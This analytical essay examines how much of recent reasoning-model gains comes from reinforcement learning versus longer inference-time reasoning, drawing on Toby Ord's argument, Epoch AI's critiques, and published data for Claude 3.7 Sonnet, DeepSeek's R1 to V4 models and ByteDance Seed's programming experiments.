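In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agreed that giving a model more inference is often more efficient than giving it more RL on tasks it can already solve with more inference. It was less convinced by the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the axis numbers and the slopes are based on few data points.

The labelled chart in Ord's revision resolves the first complaint for the slopes, because a slope on a logarithmic axis depends only on ratios. Absolute numbers would still help with the forecast, which depends on how close RL is to overtaking pre-training. The second complaint still stands because the o3 chart, though it covers a wider range, comes from the same company and the same kind of mathematics test.

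Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on how the RL is done. It cited the ScaleRL study, in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of a common one, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of training costs. Epoch AI thought that better algorithms and more varied training tasks had probably improved the returns since then.

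In his revision, Ord noted that other leading companies' models were about as good as OpenAI's, and took this as a sign that none of them had found a much more efficient way to scale RL. However, companies can reach similar scores with very different amounts of RL, and their 2025 results don't rule out better methods later. Epoch AI also noted that the gap could be wider than Ord estimated, because his inference figures mostly come from longer reasoning and leave out other uses of test-time compute, such as generating several answers and choosing the best.

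### Whether RL raises the ceiling

A commenter on Ord's essay objected that the rule describes only the steep part of the S-curve. Further along, the commenter argued, a model gains little from extra tokens, and RL is meant to raise the level at which the gains flatten out. The commenter supposed that Grok 4 had received perhaps 10,000 times more RL than its purely pre-trained version. By Ord's rule, the pre-trained version should match Grok 4 with 100 times the inference compute, which the commenter doubted.

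Ord answered that RL lets models make good use of much longer chains of thought, and that most of its benefit comes from this. But a company that wants the benefit has to pay for the RL once and for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. The commenter thought that most people would already accept this, and that another thousandfold increase in RL would help at least as much as the last one, largely by making still longer reasoning useful.

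The objection is right that the rule has limits, because no amount of extra inference can substitute for more RL at an accuracy the older model never reaches. Epoch AI made the same point about many of METR's tasks, which some models could not do without more RL, however much test-time compute they used.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about how to count gains that need both training and longer answers. Ord stresses the extra tokens because they add to the cost of every use, while the commenter stresses the RL because the tokens would be useless without it.

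In the same discussion, Ord estimated that RL might contribute about 20% of future gains at a fixed number of tokens, assuming companies increase RL compute 100-fold and inference compute 10,000-fold. RL compute then gets two tenfold increases and inference compute gets four. Each RL increase has half the effect, so RL contributes a quarter as much as inference. If both grew by the same factor, RL's share would be a third. The estimate therefore depends on how much companies increase each kind of compute, as well as on the two slopes.

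OpenAI gave o1 further RL on programming problems, which raised its rating on the contest site Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807. A hand-designed system that generated many solutions and selected the best ones raised it by another 407 points, to 2,214. The extra inference therefore added about three times as much as the extra training. But an early checkpoint of o3 reached 2,724 without that system, well above o1 with both improvements. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each gain, so we can't compare the gains per unit of compute.

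The gap was smaller at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The specialised o1 scored 213 points out of 600 under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362 when OpenAI allowed it 10,000. A later version of o3 scored 396 with 50 submissions, which OpenAI chose from about 1,000 attempts at each problem. The specialised o1 could therefore produce many of the right programs, but it needed thousands of submissions, which it would not have on a task where nobody can check the answers.

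### Why a constant inefficiency does not flatten a line

Ord connected the slow returns to how little information RL provides. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token it tries to predict. In RL, it often gets a single pass or fail at the end of an attempt, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

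Another commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, pointed out that a constant disadvantage cannot explain a shallow slope. If RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute for the same gain, accuracy depends on:

log₁₀(C / 10,000) = log₁₀(C) − 4

The line shifts right by four orders of magnitude and keeps the same slope. It becomes flatter only if RL grows less efficient as training continues. Jacob suggested several ways this could happen. One is that a pass or fail result carries one bit of information when the model passes half the time, but only about 0.47 bits when it passes 90% of the time. The model may also start to overfit its training problems, which more and better data could reduce. A third is that longer attempts spread a single result over more tokens.

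Jacob guessed that a gain from 100 times more pre-training would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, well below Ord's million.

Ord agreed that low information alone does not explain the slope, and worked through what longer attempts might do. In the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, answer length grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If each step costs as much as the answers it generates, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps:

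compute ∝ steps², so log(steps) = ½ × log(compute)

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. Ord offered this explanation tentatively, and it rests on some large assumptions. Jacob added that developers could avoid some of the loss by controlling answer length during training.

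Longer answers therefore raise accuracy on the training plot by giving each checkpoint more tokens, but they also flatten the line by increasing the compute each training step uses. Even if OpenAI published the answer length of every checkpoint, the plot would not show how accurate the model could have become with the same training compute and shorter answers.

### The forecast a year later

Ord told one commenter that progress would probably slow down, but models have kept improving quickly since his essay and are now well beyond GPT-5. The essay's main claim was narrower: companies would get less progress from adding compute, and more of that progress would come from longer reasoning. Fast progress does not refute this, because it could also have come from better algorithms, training data and base models. Companies usually keep their RL compute confidential, so outsiders can't tell how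 much of the improvement came from scaling up RL.

Attempts at hard problems can now use a great many tokens, as Ord expected, but the number needed for a given result has also fallen quickly. On one level of the FrontierMath benchmark, it fell by a factor of almost nine in eight months of 2025. By Ord's rule, RL alone would have needed roughly 75 times more compute to achieve that. But the models compared also differ in other ways, so better base models or more concise reasoning may explain as much of the drop as RL does. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, in which case the added cost of longer reasoning would not last as long as Ord feared.

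Longer answers may also reflect larger tasks. A job that takes a person ten times as long may need ten times as many tokens, even if the model is just as efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring an AI system's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. Its author suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing more at the same share of human cost, but illustrated the idea with invented data. The distinction matters less for the o1 and o3 charts, because AIME problems do not get bigger from one model to the next, so a model that writes more is putting more effort into the same task.

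## Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its presumed base model: a published division of the gain

OpenAI's training charts don't show how many tokens each checkpoint used, but outsiders could count the tokens used by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Two analyses used those counts to divide the model's improvement between training and longer reasoning. Training accounts for about half of the gain in one analysis and much less in the other.

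Claude 3.7 Sonnet suits this analysis because users can switch extended thinking, its long reasoning mode, on or off and limit its length. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), both modes run the same model, so the scores at different settings are points on one curve. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that Anthropic trained extended thinking with reinforcement learning.

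Both analyses start from the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024 and assume that Claude 3.7 is this model with reasoning training added. The main support for this assumption is that Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes Claude 3.7 in its standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

The scores come from Epoch AI, which tested both models on GPQA Diamond, MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems), and the OTIS Mock AIME, an unofficial imitation of the AIME. It ran most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, and eight times on MATH level 5. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the older model and Claude 3.7 with thinking turned off also wrote out some working.

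### Half the gain with thinking turned off

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI published the first estimate in August 2025. As in their comparison of GPT-4o with o1, they measured progress by the increase in pre-training compute that would have had the same effect, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. To find it, they fitted an S-curve to the scores of models with different amounts of pre-training compute. They then read off the compute that matched the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

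For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, the central estimate of the gain was a factor of about ten, with a range from one to 100. With thinking turned off, the gain was about half as large on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold gain would then consist of a factor of about 3.2 from training and another 3.2 from extended thinking, since the two multiply to ten.

Ho and Berg noted that even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and that extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. The half of the gain that they credit to training therefore includes the benefit of answers at least twice as long. They also warned that the split depends on how much thinking the testers allow. A larger thinking budget tends to increase the total gain but leaves the gain with thinking off unchanged, so training's share falls.

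### Ord's RL boost

Ord used the same data to correct for the extra length. The RL boost is Claude 3.7's lead over the base model at the base model's usual answer length, and the boost from longer reasoning is Claude 3.7's further gain as its answers grow from that length to their longest.

Claude 3.7 wrote longer answers than the base model even with thinking off, so nobody had measured it at the base model's length. Ord drew a straight line through Claude 3.7's scores on a logarithmic token axis, extended it back to that length, and measured how far below the line the base model's score fell.

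| Benchmark | RL boost | Boost from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as the base model's. Anthropic charges the same per token for both models, so each of those answers costs about 30 times as much to generate.

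### Why the two estimates differ

Most of the disagreement on MATH level 5 arises because Claude 3.7's answers are two to three times as long as the base model's even with thinking off. A gain of 28 points from 30 times the tokens is about 5.7 points per doubling. If Claude 3.7's score with thinking off lies on Ord's line, it should be about 12 points above the base model's at twice the length and 15 points above at three times the length. That is 34% to 44% of the whole gain, not far from Ho and Berg's half. Ord attributes only six of those points to training and the rest to the extra tokens.

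The division also depends on whether the gain is measured in points or in equivalent compute. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in pre-training compute, once models were large enough to do better than chance. Where that relationship is linear, each part of the gain has the same share in points as in compute on a logarithmic scale. Near the top of a benchmark, the S-curve flattens and each further point corresponds to a larger increase in compute, so measuring in compute gives more weight to the last points, which Claude 3.7 gains by thinking longer.

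Ho and Berg's half is thus an estimate, in terms of pre-training compute, of what users get from the new model with thinking off, including the benefit of its longer answers. Ord's RL boost is an estimate of the upward shift at the base model's answer length. Ho and Berg's estimate is more useful for someone deciding whether to switch models and leave thinking off, provided they count the cost of the extra tokens. Ord's is closer to the effect of training at a fixed number of tokens, but it applies only to short answers.

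### What the reverse order would need

Ord's calculation first switches from the base model to Claude 3.7, then lengthens the answers. The opposite order could divide the gain differently if the two models' curves have different slopes. That order requires the base model's score at Claude 3.7's longest answer length, but the data contain only one score for the base model on each benchmark. The table shows how many points would be attributed to training in the opposite order, under three assumptions about the missing score.

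| Base model's gain from longer answers | MATH level 5 | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as Claude 3.7 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Half as much | 20 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| Nothing | 34 | 24 | 49 |

If the base model gained half as much from longer answers as Claude 3.7 did, training would account for most of the improvement on all three benchmarks. The first row is unlikely if, as Ord argues, a model needs RL to make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord's conclusion that most of the gain comes "from inference-scaling" is therefore correct about what users must pay for, but it does not show that the older model could have made the same gain by thinking longer.

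Anthropic did publish one chart with a curve for each model, showing scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, against the number of steps allowed. Both curves start at about the same score and rise with more steps, but Claude 3.7's rises faster. If accuracy on mathematics behaved the same way, the correct division of the gain would lie between the first and last rows of the table. However, the chart counts steps on a computer rather than reasoning tokens, and Anthropic also credited Claude 3.7's results on such tasks to separate training as an agent.

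Getting the missing mathematics scores would take some care, because the October model has no extended thinking. A tester could ask it for much longer working, or repeatedly return its answer and tell it to check for mistakes. The tester could also sample many answers and choose one. Anthropic raised Claude 3.7's GPQA score to 84.8% this way, using the compute of 256 samples and a separate model to pick the best. But sampling uses tokens differently from a single long chain of thought, so the results would have to be compared with a Claude 3.7 curve made the same way.

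We also can't estimate the missing score from other models' scores at a similar number of tokens. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study, found that token use varied widely even between models of similar accuracy, and that models that used more tokens were not necessarily more accurate.

### Straight lines, S-curves and small samples

Anthropic found that Claude 3.7's accuracy on mathematics rose logarithmically with its thinking tokens, which supports a straight line on a logarithmic token axis over the range Anthropic tested. Ord's estimate of the RL boost depends on the line staying straight below that range, at half or a third of the length that Claude 3.7 writes with thinking off.

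An invented example shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Suppose a reasoning model scores 20% at 2,000 tokens and 50% at 16,000, and the base model scores 5% at 1,000. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic token axis gives the reasoning model 10% at 1,000 tokens, so the RL boost is five points of the 45-point total gain. A standard S-curve, which is straight in log-odds, flattens as it approaches zero and gives 13.6% instead. The RL boost is then 8.6 points, and its share of the gain rises from 11% to 19%.

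Near the top of a benchmark, the S-curve has the opposite effect. If the reasoning model scores 70% at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 16,000, extrapolating to 1,000 tokens gives 63.3% with the straight line and 59.8% with the S-curve. If the base model scores 57% at 1,000 tokens, the RL boost is 6.3 points with the line and 2.8 with the S-curve.

Ord acknowledged that a straight line was probably a poor fit so close to zero on the mock AIME, and tried S-curves instead. With each S-curve, the boost from longer reasoning remained much larger than the boost from RL, which is plausible given the initial estimates of 45 points and four points, respectively. The small RL boost is much less certain, because the test has only 45 problems, according to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, and four points is less than two problems.

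Ord's conclusion is easiest to overturn on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI measured the October model's accuracy as 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. If the model's true score were two standard errors lower, the RL boost would rise from 9 points to 15 and equal the boost from longer reasoning. If it were two standard errors higher, the RL boost would fall to 3 points.

Test settings can matter even more than sampling error. Anthropic reported 65% for the October model on GPQA Diamond, ten points above Epoch AI's result, and Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in how the two organisations ran the test. According to the AI publication Towards AI, Anthropic reported 68.0% for Claude 3.7 with thinking off, only three points above its figure for the October model, before any correction for answer length. Those two scores may also come from different settings, so they do not replace Ord's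 estimate, but they make a nine-point RL boost look high.

### If the base model was a different one

According to its system card, Claude 3.7's training data included web pages up to November 2024, after the October model's release, so it had at least some training that the October model could not have had. Anthropic might have continued training the same model on newer data or started from a different one. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, a commentary from the time of release, described the new model as an upgrade to the underlying Claude model combined with optional reasoning.

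Estimates of training compute are too uncertain to show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more pre-training than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10²⁵, but its range for the newer model runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

Ord argued that a better base model would only strengthen the conclusion. If Anthropic had improved the model in other ways before adding reasoning, those improvements would account for some of the six points on MATH level 5, and the RL boost would be smaller. For example, if the true base model scored three points higher than the presumed one at the same length, the RL boost would be three points and longer reasoning would account for 90% of the remaining gain.

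The argument fails if the true starting point was weaker than the October model. That is possible because the October model had already been fine-tuned for release, and Anthropic may have begun the reasoning training from an earlier stage. For the RL boost to match the boost from longer reasoning, the true base model would have to score 22 points lower than the October model on MATH level 5 and 41 points lower on the mock AIME, but only six points lower on GPQA Diamond. The choice between the two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes little difference on GPQA Diamond, where the June 2024 version scored 56% and the October version 58% in Epoch AI's earlier tests.

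Even if the presumed base model is the right one, the result might not carry over to other companies' models. Anthropic said it had optimised its reasoning models somewhat less for mathematics and programming competitions and more for practical work, which may have kept the RL boost on the two mathematics tests small.

Anthropic was in a much better position to make the comparison. It tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 during development, including an early one "with minimal finetuning", and used both thinking modes where possible. It ran these tests to detect dangerous capabilities, and the system card mainly gives results for the final model. Running the early snapshot on the three benchmarks at several answer lengths would have given a curve for a model much closer to the real starting point.

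## DeepSeek's models: accuracy and answer length rising together

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published data on how answer length changed as a model went through RL, which OpenAI left out of its o1 charts. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has two plots of one training run, one showing accuracy on AIME 2024 and the other average answer length, both against training steps. DeepSeek has also given token counts for several later models.

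### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model. DeepSeek trained it directly from the pre-trained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual stage in which a model first learns to imitate worked examples. The run lasted 10,400 steps, and at each step the model attempted each of 32 questions 16 times.

An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, with equal weight, for marking off its reasoning and its answer in the required format. Neither reward depended on length. DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the whole group of 16 at the same question:

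advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the correct four. The same reward can produce either kind of progress. The model learns a better method if those four used one, but it learns to write more if they were right because they were longer and included more checking.

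The training method also affects length. DeepSeek notes that PPO, a common alternative to GRPO, can limit how long answers grow because it applies a penalty at every token for departing from a reference model.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in the version published in *Nature*, reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem, and that its answers grew steadily longer over the training run.

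Some of this 62-point gain may have little to do with reasoning, because a model fresh from pre-training has not yet learned to answer questions in a set format. DeepSeek-V3, which had more conventional training from the same base model, scored 39.2% on the same test, 39 points below R1-Zero.

### Joining the two plots

We can combine the plots into a training path by reading accuracy from one and length from the other at several training steps, then plotting each pair as a point. The readings in this table are invented to show the method.

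| Training step | Accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 1,000 tokens |
| 2,000 | 45% | 2,000 tokens |
| 4,000 | 55% | 4,000 tokens |
| 8,000 | 65% | 8,000 tokens |

This path rises ten points each time the tokens double, and also each time the training steps double, because length grows in proportion to steps. Ord observed roughly that pattern in DeepSeek's run. When length is exactly proportional to steps, the path has the same shape as accuracy plotted against steps on a logarithmic axis, so a smooth path adds no evidence that the tokens caused the gain.

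Either better reasoning or longer answers could explain the gain, as with any training path. To tell them apart, a tester would have to make the step-1,000 checkpoint continue to 8,000 tokens and stop the step-8,000 checkpoint at 1,000 tokens.

DeepSeek released the base model and the final R1-Zero model but not the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders could compare only the start and end of the run this way. Guo and colleagues report scores for the stages of training that led to the main R1 model, including a rise from 59.0% to 74.0% on AIME 2024 between the first two, but they do not report answer lengths for those stages.

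The two R1-Zero plots are also based on different questions, with accuracy measured on AIME and length on the training set. DeepSeek says that R1 uses more tokens on harder problems, and the difference can be large. Among the correct answers DeepSeek collected from an R1 checkpoint for use as training examples, the mathematics answers averaged about 6,100 tokens and the logic answers about 2,700. The released R1 averaged 12,000 tokens on AIME 2025.

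If AIME answers were always twice as long as training answers, using training lengths instead of AIME lengths would only shift the path sideways on a logarithmic axis. If the ratio changed during training, the slope of the path would also be wrong.

### The jump at step 8,200

For the first 8,200 steps, DeepSeek capped each training attempt at 32,768 tokens. It then doubled the cap to 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. Because a model changes little over a few training steps, this is the closest the run comes to the missing experiment of testing one model under two caps. If DeepSeek also doubled the cap in its AIME tests at the same time, the sudden jump in accuracy would mostly come from the same model finishing answers that the old cap would have cut off.

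DeepSeek gives 32,768 tokens as the limit for its benchmark tests. If that limit applied throughout the AIME plot, the higher token limit in training cannot have raised the test scores directly, and the model itself must have improved, perhaps because long attempts that were previously cut off could now earn a reward.

DeepSeek's other evidence about the run is just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which often mark where a model reconsiders its work, and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. But longer answers contain more words of every kind, so a count per thousand tokens would better show whether the reasoning had changed. "Wait" also became much more common after step 8,000, around when the cap changed.

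Results by difficulty are more informative. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels, R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and then stayed there. Its answers during training kept getting longer, so the later extra length seems to have added little on easy problems. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, but this could come from better reasoning, longer answers or both, so the run as a whole is inconclusive.

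### R1-0528: nearly twice the tokens

DeepSeek released R1-0528, an update to R1, in May 2025. Its model card (copy hosted by FriendliAI) reports that accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70% to 87.5% while the average answer grew from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens. The card attributes the improvement to greater "thinking depth".

NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 0528* lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the base model of the update, and the original R1 used the same base. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek kept the architecture and used better algorithms and more computing power. A stronger base model therefore probably does not explain the gain, but because the algorithms also changed, comparing the two versions does not isolate the effect of more RL.

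Going from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens is slightly less than one doubling. For longer answers to explain the whole 17.5-point gain, the original R1's accuracy would have had to rise by about 19 points per doubling. The o1 test-time plot implies a rise of about nine points per doubling. If R1 improved at that rate, longer answers would account for 8 or 9 points of the gain, and the remaining nine or so would be an upward shift in the curve at 23,000 tokens.

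Some models have much steeper curves. Qwen3.5-4B gained about 22 points per doubling of its token cap between 16,000 and 64,000, though much of that came from finishing answers that the lower caps had cut off. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528* reproduces DeepSeek's test settings, which allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The original R1's answers averaged 12,000 tokens, so probably few of them reached that limit.

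The curve has therefore probably shifted upward at 23,000 tokens. We can't tell whether R1-0528 is also better at 12,000 tokens or has only learned to use a longer answer, which would be an extension of the curve. Stopping the model at 12,000 tokens and forcing an answer would settle this.

### V3.2 and Speciale: changing the length penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained with different length penalties. The reward for the standard V3.2 included a penalty for long answers, which R1-Zero's did not. A short correct attempt therefore received a higher reward than a long correct one, so GRPO favoured concise answers. DeepSeek strictly limited this model's answer length to lower its cost and response time. It reduced the penalty for V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version meant to test the potential of longer reasoning.

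The paper gives average output length, rounded to the nearest thousand tokens, beside each score. The last column is the difference in accuracy divided by the number of doublings in length. HMMT is a mathematics tournament for school students, IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | Speciale | Points per doubling |
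|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) | 6 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) | 13 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2% (18,000) | 94.4% (25,000) | 9 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% (16,000) | 88.7% (27,000) | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 7 |

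Speciale scores higher and writes more than V3.2 on all seven benchmarks. DeepSeek attributes the higher scores to the extra reasoning tokens. But it also trained Speciale only on reasoning problems, while V3.2 was also trained to use tools and follow users' preferences, and it gave Speciale additional data and a reward method from an earlier project on mathematical proofs. Any of these changes could have improved Speciale's reasoning at a fixed length. V3.2's stricter length penalty could also have made it better than Speciale at short lengths, in which case their curves would cross. The scores alone are therefore not enough to tell which model is more accurate at a given length.

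Comparing them with the older R1 models is more revealing, because all four took AIME 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 70.0% | 12,000 |
| R1-0528 | 87.5% | 23,000 |
| V3.2 | 93.1% | 16,000 |
| V3.2-Speciale | 96.0% | 23,000 |

R1-0528 and Speciale use the same number of tokens, 23,000, so Speciale's 8.5-point lead directly measures the upward shift at that length. V3.2 scores 5.6 points higher than R1-0528 with only 16,000 tokens. Unless extra tokens would lower its accuracy, its curve must be at least 5.6 points higher at 23,000 tokens. V3.2 also needs at most 16,000 tokens to match R1-0528's 87.5%, a leftward shift by a factor of at least 1.4. One measurement per model is enough for this comparison because accuracy rose while answer length fell.

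The 8.5-point shift is small, equal to between two and three of AIME 2025's 30 problems. The test settings also differed, with DeepSeek sampling R1-0528's answers with less randomness and a shorter maximum length. The problems were public by the time DeepSeek trained V3.2, so the newer models' training data could have included them.

We also can't credit the whole shift to RL. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's reasoning gains to more RL, on which it spent over 10% of the cost of pre-training. But V3.2 started from a later base model than R1, and DeepSeek pre-trained that base on about 950 billion more tokens while changing how the model attends to long texts. An intermediate version with the new attention method performed about as well as its predecessor, so the attention change probably didn't cause the gain, but the differences between R1's base model and the later one could still explain some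 of it.

The same reasoning applies when comparing models from different companies. On GPQA Diamond, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 91.9% using 8,000 tokens, while Speciale scored 85.7% using 16,000. DeepSeek acknowledges that Speciale uses tokens much less efficiently than Gemini.

### V4: scores by effort setting

DeepSeek's next generation of models offers a choice of reasoning length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, each with three modes (Non-think, High and Max). DeepSeek first trained separate specialists with a different length penalty and maximum length for each mode. It then trained each final model to imitate more than ten specialists, so V4-Pro's scores in all three modes come from a single model, and the same is true of V4-Flash.

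| Benchmark | Flash: Non-think | Flash: High | Flash: Max | Pro: Non-think | Pro: High | Pro: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 40.8% | 91.9% | 94.8% | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 1.0% | 19.1% | 33.0% | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 23.1% | 28.9% | 34.1% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

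Both models gain little from Max on HMMT, where High already scores above 90%, but much more on Apex. A company that tested only on HMMT could conclude that longer reasoning stops helping near High. However, the modes differ in their instructions as well as in length. Max adds an instruction to be as thorough as possible, and on mathematics DeepSeek also asked V4-Pro in Max mode to prove its answers.

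These scores don't include token counts, which limits what we can infer about the gap between Flash and Pro. On Apex, Flash at Max beats Pro at High, but we don't know how many more tokens it needed. On HMMT, Flash beats Pro by nine points in Non-think mode, while Pro leads in the other two modes. The two models' curves may cross at short lengths, or Flash may write more than Pro when thinking is off.

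Factual recall is the exception. On SimpleQA-Verified, Pro in Non-think mode, limited to 8,000 tokens, scores 11 points higher than Flash at Max, so Pro's curve is higher over the range DeepSeek tested. DeepSeek expected this because larger models retain more knowledge from pre-training, so little of this upward shift comes from RL.

The successor to V4-Flash has a finer effort control. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 lifts the model's average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. This is movement along one model's curve, at about seven percentage points per doubling of output tokens.

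The paper also reports a Codeforces rating of 3,471 for V4.1-Flash, up from 3,289 for V4-Flash, but without token counts these ratings don't show how the accuracy-versus-token curve moved. V4-Flash's rating was 3,052 in the V4 paper, so scores from the two papers should not be plotted together.

The slope of V4.1-Flash offers a rough check on the earlier pairs. Speciale's lead over V3.2 averages about eight points per doubling of tokens across the seven benchmarks, close to what V4.1-Flash gains from extra tokens with no further training. Speciale's lead could therefore come mostly from using more tokens on a curve much like V3.2's. The step from R1 to R1-0528 was more than twice as steep, so longer answers are less likely to explain all of it. Both comparisons use a slope measured on a newer model and a different mix of benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence than the match between R1-0528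 and Speciale at 23,000 tokens.

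## ByteDance Seed: plotting every checkpoint by accuracy and answer length

In their April 2026 study of competitive programming, Zhang and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's accuracy against its answer length and used the resulting line to compare training methods. DeepSeek had plotted the two measures separately for R1-Zero.

The ByteDance Seed team started from Seed-OSS-36B-Base, an open model with 36 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 worked solutions, then used RL on about 10,000 problems from sites such as Codeforces. At each RL step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems and could write up to 90,000 tokens per attempt.

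They tested the checkpoints on 456 problems from school and university programming contests. *AetherCode* (2025) introduced this benchmark, for which 67 experienced programmers added test cases until the tests accepted every correct program in a large collection and rejected every wrong one, so a wrong program is unlikely to pass by luck. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score in that paper, 35.5%, but with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so that score isn't comparable with those below.

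The model's answers grew longer during RL, as R1-Zero's had, and accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the average length doubled. In the basic run, accuracy levelled off at about 33%, when answers averaged roughly 70,000 tokens.

### Training on verification first

Two training changes moved this line. The first trained the model to judge solutions before training it to write them. The model read a problem and a proposed program, reasoned about whether the program was correct, and earned a reward of one for the right verdict. The 160,000 programs came from earlier RL runs, and automatic tests had already labelled each one.

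From the start, the model accepted about 96% of the correct programs, but it also accepted too many wrong ones. At first, only 78% of the programs it accepted were correct, and training raised this to 89%.

Zhang and colleagues then gave this checkpoint the usual RL on writing programs. It reached about 38% accuracy with answers of around 70,000 tokens, five points more than the basic run at a similar length. They suspect the model had become better at checking its own work. The warm-up had raised its accuracy from about 20% to 26% before this second stage of RL began. That gain is about as large as the final lead, so the warm-up seems to have raised the line without changing its slope much.

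The warm-up also took extra training, which a chart of accuracy against answer length leaves out. It lasted about 420 steps, and verdicts averaged about 10,000 tokens by the end. If each step had 512 attempts, as in the main training, the warm-up used roughly two billion tokens, about as many as 60 steps of writing programs at 70,000 tokens per answer. Another 60 steps under the same limit would probably not have closed the gap, because the basic run had already levelled off.

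When the researchers raised the token limit to 120,000 for the warmed-up run, accuracy kept rising along roughly the same line. They did not report doing the same for the basic run. Its answers averaged 70,000 tokens, so many of its attempts were probably hitting the 90,000-token limit, which may explain some of its plateau.

A test with equal numbers of training steps found a much smaller benefit. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small models on mathematics. One version spent 400 steps on verification and 600 on solving problems, while the other spent all 1,000 on solving problems. The verification warm-up raised average accuracy from 20.2% to 21.6% for the smallest model and from 28.5% to 29.1% for the middle one, but lowered it from 38.9% to 38.7% for the largest. These models are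 much smaller than ByteDance's and wrote far shorter answers, so the benefit may depend on model size, subject or answer length.

Chen and colleagues also trained models only on verification, which shortened their answers. The largest of these models averaged 38.4% accuracy with about 1,150 tokens per answer, while the version trained only on solving problems averaged 38.9% with about 4,460. However, the verification-trained model was less accurate on some hard problems, scoring 11.7% on AIME 2025 against 18.1% for the version trained on solving problems.

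### A random length limit

The second change, randomized clipping, made the line steeper. Under a fixed limit of 90,000 tokens, a correct program earns the full reward at 89,999 tokens and nothing at 90,001. Randomized clipping instead draws the limit L at random, so a long answer earns a reward only if the limit happens to be high enough. On average:

reward = score × probability that L is at least the answer's length

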